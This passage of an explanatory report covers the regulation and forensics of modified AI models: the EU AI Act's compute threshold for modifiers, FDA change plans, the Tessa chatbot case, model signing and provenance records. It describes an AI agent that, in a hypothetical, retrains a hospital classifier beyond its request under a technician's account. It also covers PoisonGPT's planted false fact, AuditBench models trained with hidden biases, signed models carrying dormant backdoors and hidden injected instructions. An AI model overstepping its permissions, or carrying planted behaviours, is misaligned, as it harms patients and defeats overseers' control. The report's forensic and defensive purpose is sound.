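where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needed about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. A company that fine-tunes all its weights on 100 million tokens uses 4.8 × 10¹⁸, or 0.0007% of the original compute. It would need 50,000 times as much data, 5 trillion tokens, to reach the threshold.

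If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk (one of the most capable models) and one third of 10²³ for any other. In the example, the substitute threshold would be 3.3 × 10²², about a seventh of the real one. A modifier who knows less about the original model may therefore become a provider sooner.

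A modifier who crosses the threshold generally has to document only the modification, including any new training data. For modifications below the threshold, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines state who must ensure compliance with the Act, so perhaps nobody has to update the model's documentation. An investigator who relied on a fine-tuned model's official documents could then be reading an accurate description of the model as it was before fine-tuning.

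### Why compute is a poor measure of changed behaviour

Compute measures the work that went into a modification, and a little work can be enough to do harm. The PoisonGPT edit, which changed a single fact in GPT-J, took almost no compute. GPT-J itself has six billion weights and was trained on about 400 billion tokens, which took roughly 1.4 × 10²² operations. That is below the 10²³ at which a model normally starts to count as general-purpose under the guidelines, so the threshold for modifiers would not have applied.

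The AuditBench models show that training can give a model a hidden behaviour while staying far below the threshold. Some learned to favour Russia or to flatter Anthropic's employees from a set of 6,000 conversations. If the conversations averaged 500 tokens and each was used once, the training took 3 million tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for the original Llama model. The researchers would have become providers under the guideline only if the training had been more than a million times larger.

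| Modification | Added compute, as a share of the original | Above one third? | Likely change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt, as at xAI | None | No | Can affect every answer |
| PoisonGPT's edit | Almost none | No | One false fact |
| An AuditBench model taught with conversations | About 0.00002% | No | A hidden bias, or another planted behaviour |
| Invented case: 6 trillion more tokens of similar text, after 15 trillion | 40% | Yes | Possibly slight |
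| Composer 2, on Cursor's figures | About 300% | Yes | Probably large, at least in coding |

The fourth row shows the opposite error. A developer who continues training on more of the same kind of text would become a provider even if the model's answers improved only slightly and it gained no new abilities. The last row is based on Cursor's statement that its base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. The rest is about three times the original amount, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU and the model is general enough to count as general-purpose, Cursor is probably its provider, even though Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had permission to use Kimi.

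There are reasonable arguments for using the compute threshold to allocate paperwork. A company can work out its compute before training, while measuring a change in behaviour depends on which prompts somebody chooses, as the audit experiments showed. Regulators need a rule that thousands of companies can apply without a long investigation, and one third is clear. Making every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model write the documentation of a large AI company would also be burdensome. But an investigator who treated a modification below the threshold as minor would be misusing it.

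### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles planned changes more directly. The maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. For AI, this could mean a new application for every important retraining. Congress therefore passed a law, signed on 29 December 2022, that lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker may then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

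The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts. The first describes each planned change and whether it will apply to all copies of the device or only to some sites. The second is a protocol for developing and testing the changes, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will release updates and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and combined, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

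Suppose the surgery classifier's maker has an approved plan to retrain it every year on new patients, using the same input features. The maker can release a retrained version to hospitals under the plan only if it recognises at least 90% of the patients who need surgery in a reserved test set and passes the plan's other tests. The plan wouldn't cover recommending surgery for children if the FDA had authorised the device only for adults, however well the new version performed. If a version fails a test or includes a change the plan doesn't cover, the maker has to decide under the ordinary rules whether it needs a new application. The maker usually needs one to alter the plan itself.

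This is far more useful to an investigator than a compute threshold because the plan sets out in advance what the maker could change and how well the changed device had to perform. The investigator can compare the plan with the test records and the released version. If the plan required tests that nobody ran, the change was outside the authorisation, even if the new version was better.

### Applying the tests to Tessa

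None of these public rules would have decided the dispute in 2023. The AI Act was not yet law, and Tessa was an American service. The US law on change plans dates from the end of December 2022, so Cass's upgrade probably came before it. A plan also requires a device that the FDA has authorised, and the reports of the case mention no authorisation for Tessa. US law counts software intended to prevent a disease as a medical device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements for many low-risk health apps. The contract was therefore the main test of permission at the time.

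If the EU test were applied to Tessa, the first question would be whether the original chatbot was an AI system. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so if Tessa was purely scripted, adding generative answers would have created an AI system instead of modifying one. But Tessa used AI to judge the tone of messages, which may have been enough to bring it under the Act, and the legal result would then depend on a detail that NEDA had probably never thought about.

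Tessa might not have been high-risk either. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include health advice as such. Tessa would probably have qualified only if it were a medical device that needed assessment by an outside body, and a prevention programme might fall into a lower class. If Tessa was high-risk, the upgrade looks substantial unless the initial conformity assessment had planned for generative answers. The documented system sent unexpected questions back to the script, and the new one answered them, which would affect any assessment of its accuracy and risks.

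Cass was probably already Tessa's provider because it had developed the chatbot and ran it, in which case the upgrade wouldn't have made it one under Article 25. Cass would have needed a new conformity assessment for its own change. NEDA could have become the provider instead by offering Tessa under its own name, which would have made it responsible for a feature it says it knew nothing about. Article 25(4) would then have required a written agreement with Cass about the information and technical access NEDA needed. Such an agreement might have prevented or shortened the dispute.

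NEDA's own conduct raises the question of whether it widened Tessa's intended purpose. Its programme was for people at risk of an eating disorder, and the trial had excluded those who already had one. But in a March 2023 email, Thompson told helpline volunteers that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology and would offer Tessa. People who already had a disorder used the helpline, and some of them would predictably turn to the chatbot. Thompson later said that NEDA had never meant Tessa to replace human contact. If NEDA had been the provider, a regulator could have cited her email as evidence that the intended purpose had widened, even without any change to the software.

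The upgrade allowed Tessa to write its own sentences, when before it could only repeat approved ones. If Cass did this by connecting Tessa to an existing language model without training it, the change would have used no training compute and fallen below the compute threshold. The threshold also applies to models, while the important change here was to the system around one.

An FDA-style plan would have forced Cass to be specific, because "improve question answering" is too vague to test. A testable plan would name the subjects on which Tessa could compose answers, exclude advice on calories and weight loss, and set a limit on harmful replies. If the limit were one in 10,000, Cass would need about 30,000 harmless test replies in a row to be 95% confident of meeting it. At the rate of one in 1,000 that Cass estimated for the holiday weekend, about 30 of 30,000 replies would have been harmful,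 so the upgrade would almost certainly have failed the test. That assumes test questions like the ones people asked in May 2023. If the test had used only questions about body image, all 30,000 replies might have been harmless, and Cass would have released the same feature.

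## Signed records: proposals to document each change in advance

NEDA and Cass still disagree about the 2022 upgrade partly because neither has published a record from that time showing what changed and who approved it. Several groups want developers to routinely make such records and sign them cryptographically, so that nobody can alter them later without detection. The most developed proposals are for signing model files. Others would record how a model was built, who approved it, and which version produced a particular answer.

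### How model signing works

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from some data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that data, but can't produce a new one.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The process has five steps:

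1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, either with a key the organisation already holds or with a temporary certificate tied to a verified identity.
4. If the signer uses a temporary certificate, a public log records the signing.
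5. Before loading the model, the recipient's program computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the signer's identity.

Sigstore, a service for signing software, provides the temporary certificates and the log. The signer logs in with an account from a service such as GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and the manifest go into a small separate file, so the model doesn't change.

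Suppose the supplier of the hospital's surgery classifier signs its four files, and an intruder later alters a single weight. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash computed before loading |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7b1e… | 7b1e… |
| weights-1.safetensors | 3fa9… | 3fa9… |
| weights-2.safetensors | c204… | 91d7… |
| features.json | e85d… | e85d… |

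The third row doesn't match, so verification fails. The intruder could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the signature wouldn't match the manifest, and making a new signature requires the supplier's private key. The intruder could also sign the altered files under another identity, so the recipient has to specify whose signature to expect.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates a verification failure by deleting a signed model's configuration file. The program reports only "Signature mismatch". An investigator can learn more by opening the manifest and comparing the hashes one by one. In the hospital case, this would lead to the second weight file.

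Harmless changes also make signature checks fail. IBM signs some of its Granite language models, a feature it calls experimental, and tells users that before checking a signature they should make sure they haven't added, removed or modified any files. A failed check is therefore no better evidence of malice than any other hash mismatch.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that somebody with control of a particular key or account signed exactly these files, and that the files haven't changed since. Many of the things that could go wrong at the hospital would leave the signature valid:

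| Event | Does the supplier's signature still verify? |
|---|---|
| An intruder alters a weight and can't sign the result | No |
| The supplier's technician retrains the classifier without permission and signs it | Yes |
| An intruder signs an altered model with the supplier's stolen credentials | Yes |
| An intruder puts back an older version that the supplier once signed | Yes |
| The supplier signs a model that contains a dormant backdoor | Yes |
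| A programmer breaks the data-preparation code, which is outside the signed folder | Yes |

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, writes that a signature verifies "provenance, not intent". He is particularly concerned about the older version. If the supplier had withdrawn it because it gave bad advice to elderly patients, an intruder could bring the fault back without forging anything. He proposes that the check also require a particular model name and, where possible, a version.

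A signature can identify something other than a person. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a certificate can refer to a developer or to a workload (an automated process). IBM tells users to expect the identity "Granite.Preview@ibm.com", which is a product address. That address is enough for a customer who only wants to know that the model came from IBM, but an investigator looking for the person responsible would also need IBM's records of who could use it and what triggered the signing.

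Employers have a reason to sign with a service's email address instead of an employee's. The documentation for Sigstore's container-signing tool warns that the signer's email address may be stored permanently in a public log. Signing as a service protects employees' privacy, but it leaves the most useful fact about authorship, the employee's identity, in the company's private records.

The public log does not stop a rogue insider from signing a model and releasing it under the company's name, although Sigstore also claims that it does. The log only makes the signing visible to anyone who looks. If the supplier monitored the log, it might notice a signature that none of its staff could explain. If nobody monitored it, an investigator could still establish afterwards when the model was signed.

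### From the signed file to the running model

A signature protects a hospital only if somebody checks it. The chip company NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting it. But Kliukovkin reports that people still have to check signatures manually when a system downloads a model for use.

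He works on KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models. With ordinary online storage, KServe downloads the model after its security checks have finished, so no check covers the downloaded files. He has proposed that the downloading program verify the files and refuse to start the model if the signature is wrong or missing. Rejecting models with missing signatures is important because an intruder who controls the storage can delete the signature.

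How much time hashing adds depends on when the program does it. In Kliukovkin's tests with 140 gigabytes of files, hashing during the download added less than 0.1%, while hashing afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. The proposal was still under review when he published it, and it wouldn't stop somebody from altering the files after the check. A saved record of each check would help an investigator even if every check had passed, because it would show which version the hospital was running on the day a patient died.

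Many people never run the files that the model's maker signed. To fit a language model on an ordinary computer, they download a quantised version, which stores each weight with fewer bits and usually comes from somebody else. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe this conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here Q is the quantised file, W the original weights, θ the recipe for how many bits to use where, C the calibration data, and M other components such as the tokenizer. E is the environment, which includes the compiler and the type of processor. A signature on W doesn't cover Q. The person who made Q can sign it, but they could sign a tampered version just as easily. To link Q to W, a third party has to repeat the conversion and get the same file.

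Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular quantised format on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained model files. None recorded everything a third party would need to reproduce the files. This was partly inevitable because the format has no field for the environment, but the accompanying descriptions didn't supply that information either. In a trial on four repositories, the published descriptions weren't enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After working out the missing recipe and a compiler setting, the researchers reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

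The compiler setting affects how the computer rounds. Some processors round after a multiplication and again after the following addition, while others round only once, after the addition. This tiny difference can change which values the conversion stores. Two honest people can therefore produce different files from the same model, so an investigator can't assume that a mismatch means tampering.

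Statistical tests can tell some tampering from ordinary variation, but in Liu and Tsai's experiments the test could miss changes scattered over up to about 0.2% of the weights, and it missed a targeted edit. A better solution is to make everyone's conversion produce the same file. One compiler setting did this on all the platforms they tried and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse, but it isn't the default.

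### Who built the model and who approved it

A signed manifest doesn't record how the files were produced. Other kinds of record can, and most of them can use a format called in-toto. An in-toto statement is a signed claim about a file, which it identifies by its hash. If statements from different people contain the same hash, an investigator can be sure that they concern the same version of the file.

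In a discussion of the OpenSSF project, the developer ralphbean lists three kinds that fit this format: model signatures, build records and bills of materials. The build records follow SLSA, a framework for securing the way organisations produce software. A bill of materials lists a model's ingredients, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. For the surgery classifier, a full set might look like this, with an approval added:

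| Record | Who signs it | What it might state | What it would tell the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model signature | The supplier's release service | The hashes of the four files | Whether the files have changed since the release |
| Build record | The supplier's training service | The script, settings and data that produced this version | What the supplier changed, and how |
| Bill of materials | The supplier | The base model, datasets, libraries and licences | Where the components came from |
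| Approval | The hospital's head of surgery | "I approve this version for adult patients" | Whether somebody authorised it |

The approval is the most useful record for deciding whether a change was authorised, but it gets the least attention in these proposals. It also leaves open whether the head of surgery was entitled to approve the model. In the original design of in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps of production and the keys authorised for each one. A hospital could write its approval rules in the same way. An investigator could then check the approval against the plan instead of relying on people's memories of who was in charge.

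If NEDA and Cass had both signed a statement about the 2022 version that described the new question-answering feature, they would have had little left to argue about. A signed description as vague as "systems upgrade" would have helped much less.

Keeping such records takes continuing work. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature, and that a single signature doesn't suit a model with several contributors. The tools are also unfinished. Sigstore's model project shows how to generate SLSA build records with two commercial cloud services, but *signing ml artifacts*, a paper on the OpenSSF tools, lists support for signed build records in the signing library as a goal for future releases. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects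 that the two main formats for bills of materials document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. An unsigned bill of materials can still help an investigator, but anyone with access to the file could have edited it.

### What the audit of 124,278 supply chains measured

Adoption of signed records looks low. In *Provenance for a Model You Did Not Train*, a post promoting a product that signs the actions of AI systems, Irons writes that a February 2026 audit of 124,278 AI supply chains found that 95.8% of models on Hugging Face lacked licence texts, attribution and provenance records. That figure does not measure adoption of signed records.

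*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of licences. The researchers traced datasets into models and models into applications. Of the 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, 95.8% had repositories that lacked the full text of the licence. The researchers didn't examine signatures, build records or histories of changes.

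The audit is relevant to authorisation because the maker of an open model uses a licence to give others permission to modify it. Jewitt and colleagues argue that a licence label without the licence text leaves this permission legally uncertain. They say they aren't lawyers, and a developer who chose the label "Apache 2.0" would probably struggle to convince a court that it permitted nothing. Still, an investigator who finds only a label has weaker evidence of the terms than one who finds the licence text in the files.

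They also found that, of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, 29.6% named a base model and only 7.1% named any training data. These are among the first things a bill of materials should contain, so few developers seem to publish even the basic information needed for one.

Hugging Face has supported signatures on individual uploads for some time. But according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), it didn't publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of which signatures were valid. An investigator who suspected someone inside the platform would want to check the signatures independently.

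### What a blockchain would add

In 2022 Edwards and colleagues suggested recording AI models on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold and can add to but not rewrite. Everyone involved in a change would sign it, and a majority of the blockchain's users would have to verify it before it was recorded. After an incident, an investigator would compare the suspect model with the recorded one. If they matched, the investigator might use the recorded history to trace the incident to a library update, a faulty earlier version or a mistake in the training settings. If not, Edwards and colleagues would conclude that somebody had modified the model without the participants' consent.

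A missing entry doesn't prove that a change was unauthorised, because the participants might have agreed to an urgent repair by telephone and forgotten to record it. A majority of users can confirm that the signatures on an entry are valid, but not that the training data was clean or that no manager pressed a technician to sign.

A shared ledger's one real advantage over a signed log on the hospital's own server is that no single party can delete an awkward entry. This would matter if the hospital, the supplier and the cloud company distrusted one another. A public log run by an outside organisation, such as Sigstore's, provides much of the same protection, and a hospital and its supplier can both sign a statement without a blockchain. The ledger also wouldn't necessarily identify anybody. Edwards and colleagues suggest using public keys instead of real names to protect privacy, so somebody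 would have to keep a reliable list of which key belonged to whom.

They didn't expect their proposal to be widely adopted soon, and wrote that AI model forensics "must not solely rely on the existence of cryptographic ledgers". A read-only database of hashes, which they also recommended, would give a single hospital most of the benefit at far less cost.

### Tying an answer to a version

Even a complete history of a model doesn't show which version gave a particular piece of advice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore propose model version attestation, which would link an output to the version and settings that produced it.

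They define what the link must cover and leave the mechanism open. The server could, for example, send a signed statement with every answer, containing the time and the hashes of the question, the answer, the model's manifest, the system prompt and the retrieved documents. In their story of the fraudulent financial advice, the regulator had only transcripts and supplier-reported version labels, and a supplier can change a model without changing its label. With a hash, the regulator could check whether the model it received for examination was the one that had advised the clients.

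This would work only if the supplier had kept the old version, because nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. It also relies on the server to report correctly which model it used. Liu and Tsai mention special hardware that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, which would reduce the need to trust the supplier. Even then, the same model may answer differently a second time unless the record includes the random numbers the system used. Sharif writes that no system in commercial use signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

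Without such records, an investigator has to collect whatever remains, starting with the evidence that disappears fastest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds:

| Evidence, from shortest-lived to longest-lived | When an investigator can get it |
|---|---|
| 1. Working memory of the AI chips | Almost never, unless somebody set up the capture beforehand |
| 2. The full text the model received | If the system logged it |
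| 3. Network traffic and commands in transit | If somebody was already recording them |
| 4. Memory of the host computer | While the machine is running, though analysis tools are immature |
| 5. Logs of requests and answers | If logging was on |
| 6. Document stores | At any time, but the contents may have changed |
| 7. Records of an AI agent's actions, and its stored memory | If the software kept them |
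| 8. Weights and saved versions | At any time, for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and the history of the model's production | At any time, but usually only for the original developer |

Nobody has tested this proposed ranking on a set of real investigations, and some of its positions depend on the system. For example, a company might delete its logs after a week but keep its document store for years. For the fourth kind, AiP and Zen have shown that an investigator can already recover a working model from a computer's memory.

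The person harmed usually has only the answer they received. The company running the application may have the second to seventh kinds if it chose to keep them. The model's supplier usually has the last two but has reasons to refuse requests for them, since they may contain trade secrets and other people's data. The supplier may also be in another country.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which should help with part of this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain that companies will have to retain these logs, and that a company that discovers a serious incident will have to inform the provider and the authorities. But an injured patient would still have to obtain the records from a company or an authority, perhaps through a court.

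### Changes made by AI agents

The person whose account made a change has so far been a reasonable first suspect. That assumption is weaker when AI agents run programs and edit files, because an agent normally uses the credentials of a person or a service.

Suppose a technician at the hospital asks an agent to find out why the surgery classifier has become slow. The agent decides that the model has too many input features, retrains it without some of them, and uploads the result through the technician's account. The log shows the technician's name, but the technician may not know that the model has changed. If the agent had used a service account, the log would show only the service's name. In both cases, the signature on the new version could be valid.

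To identify the person responsible, a record would have to contain at least:

- the agent's model version and instructions, and a separate identifier for this run
- who started the run, and what they asked for in their own words
- what that person allowed the agent to change, and who had given them the power to allow it
- the hashes of the classifier before and after, with the commands the agent ran
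- who approved this exact result, and when

With these facts, an investigator could tell whether a technician had asked for the retraining or had asked a harmless question and given the agent too much access. The agent may instead have followed an instruction that somebody hid in a document it read. An investigator could find that instruction only in the full text the model received, which is lost unless the system logs it.

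OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, provides some of the technical means by allowing a credential to name both a user and the program acting for them. An agent with its own identity would at least be distinguishable from the technician in the logs. But naming the user wouldn't prove that they wanted the change, just as general permission to retrain models isn't approval of this version.

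The agent must also be unable to approve its own changes, which it may be able to do if it can use the technician's open session. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, OpenSSF's signing program also works with keys kept on separate hardware devices, and a hospital could choose a device that signs only when somebody touches it. The touch would show that a person with the device was present, but not that they had read what they were signing. Somebody who approves 200 of an agent's changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.
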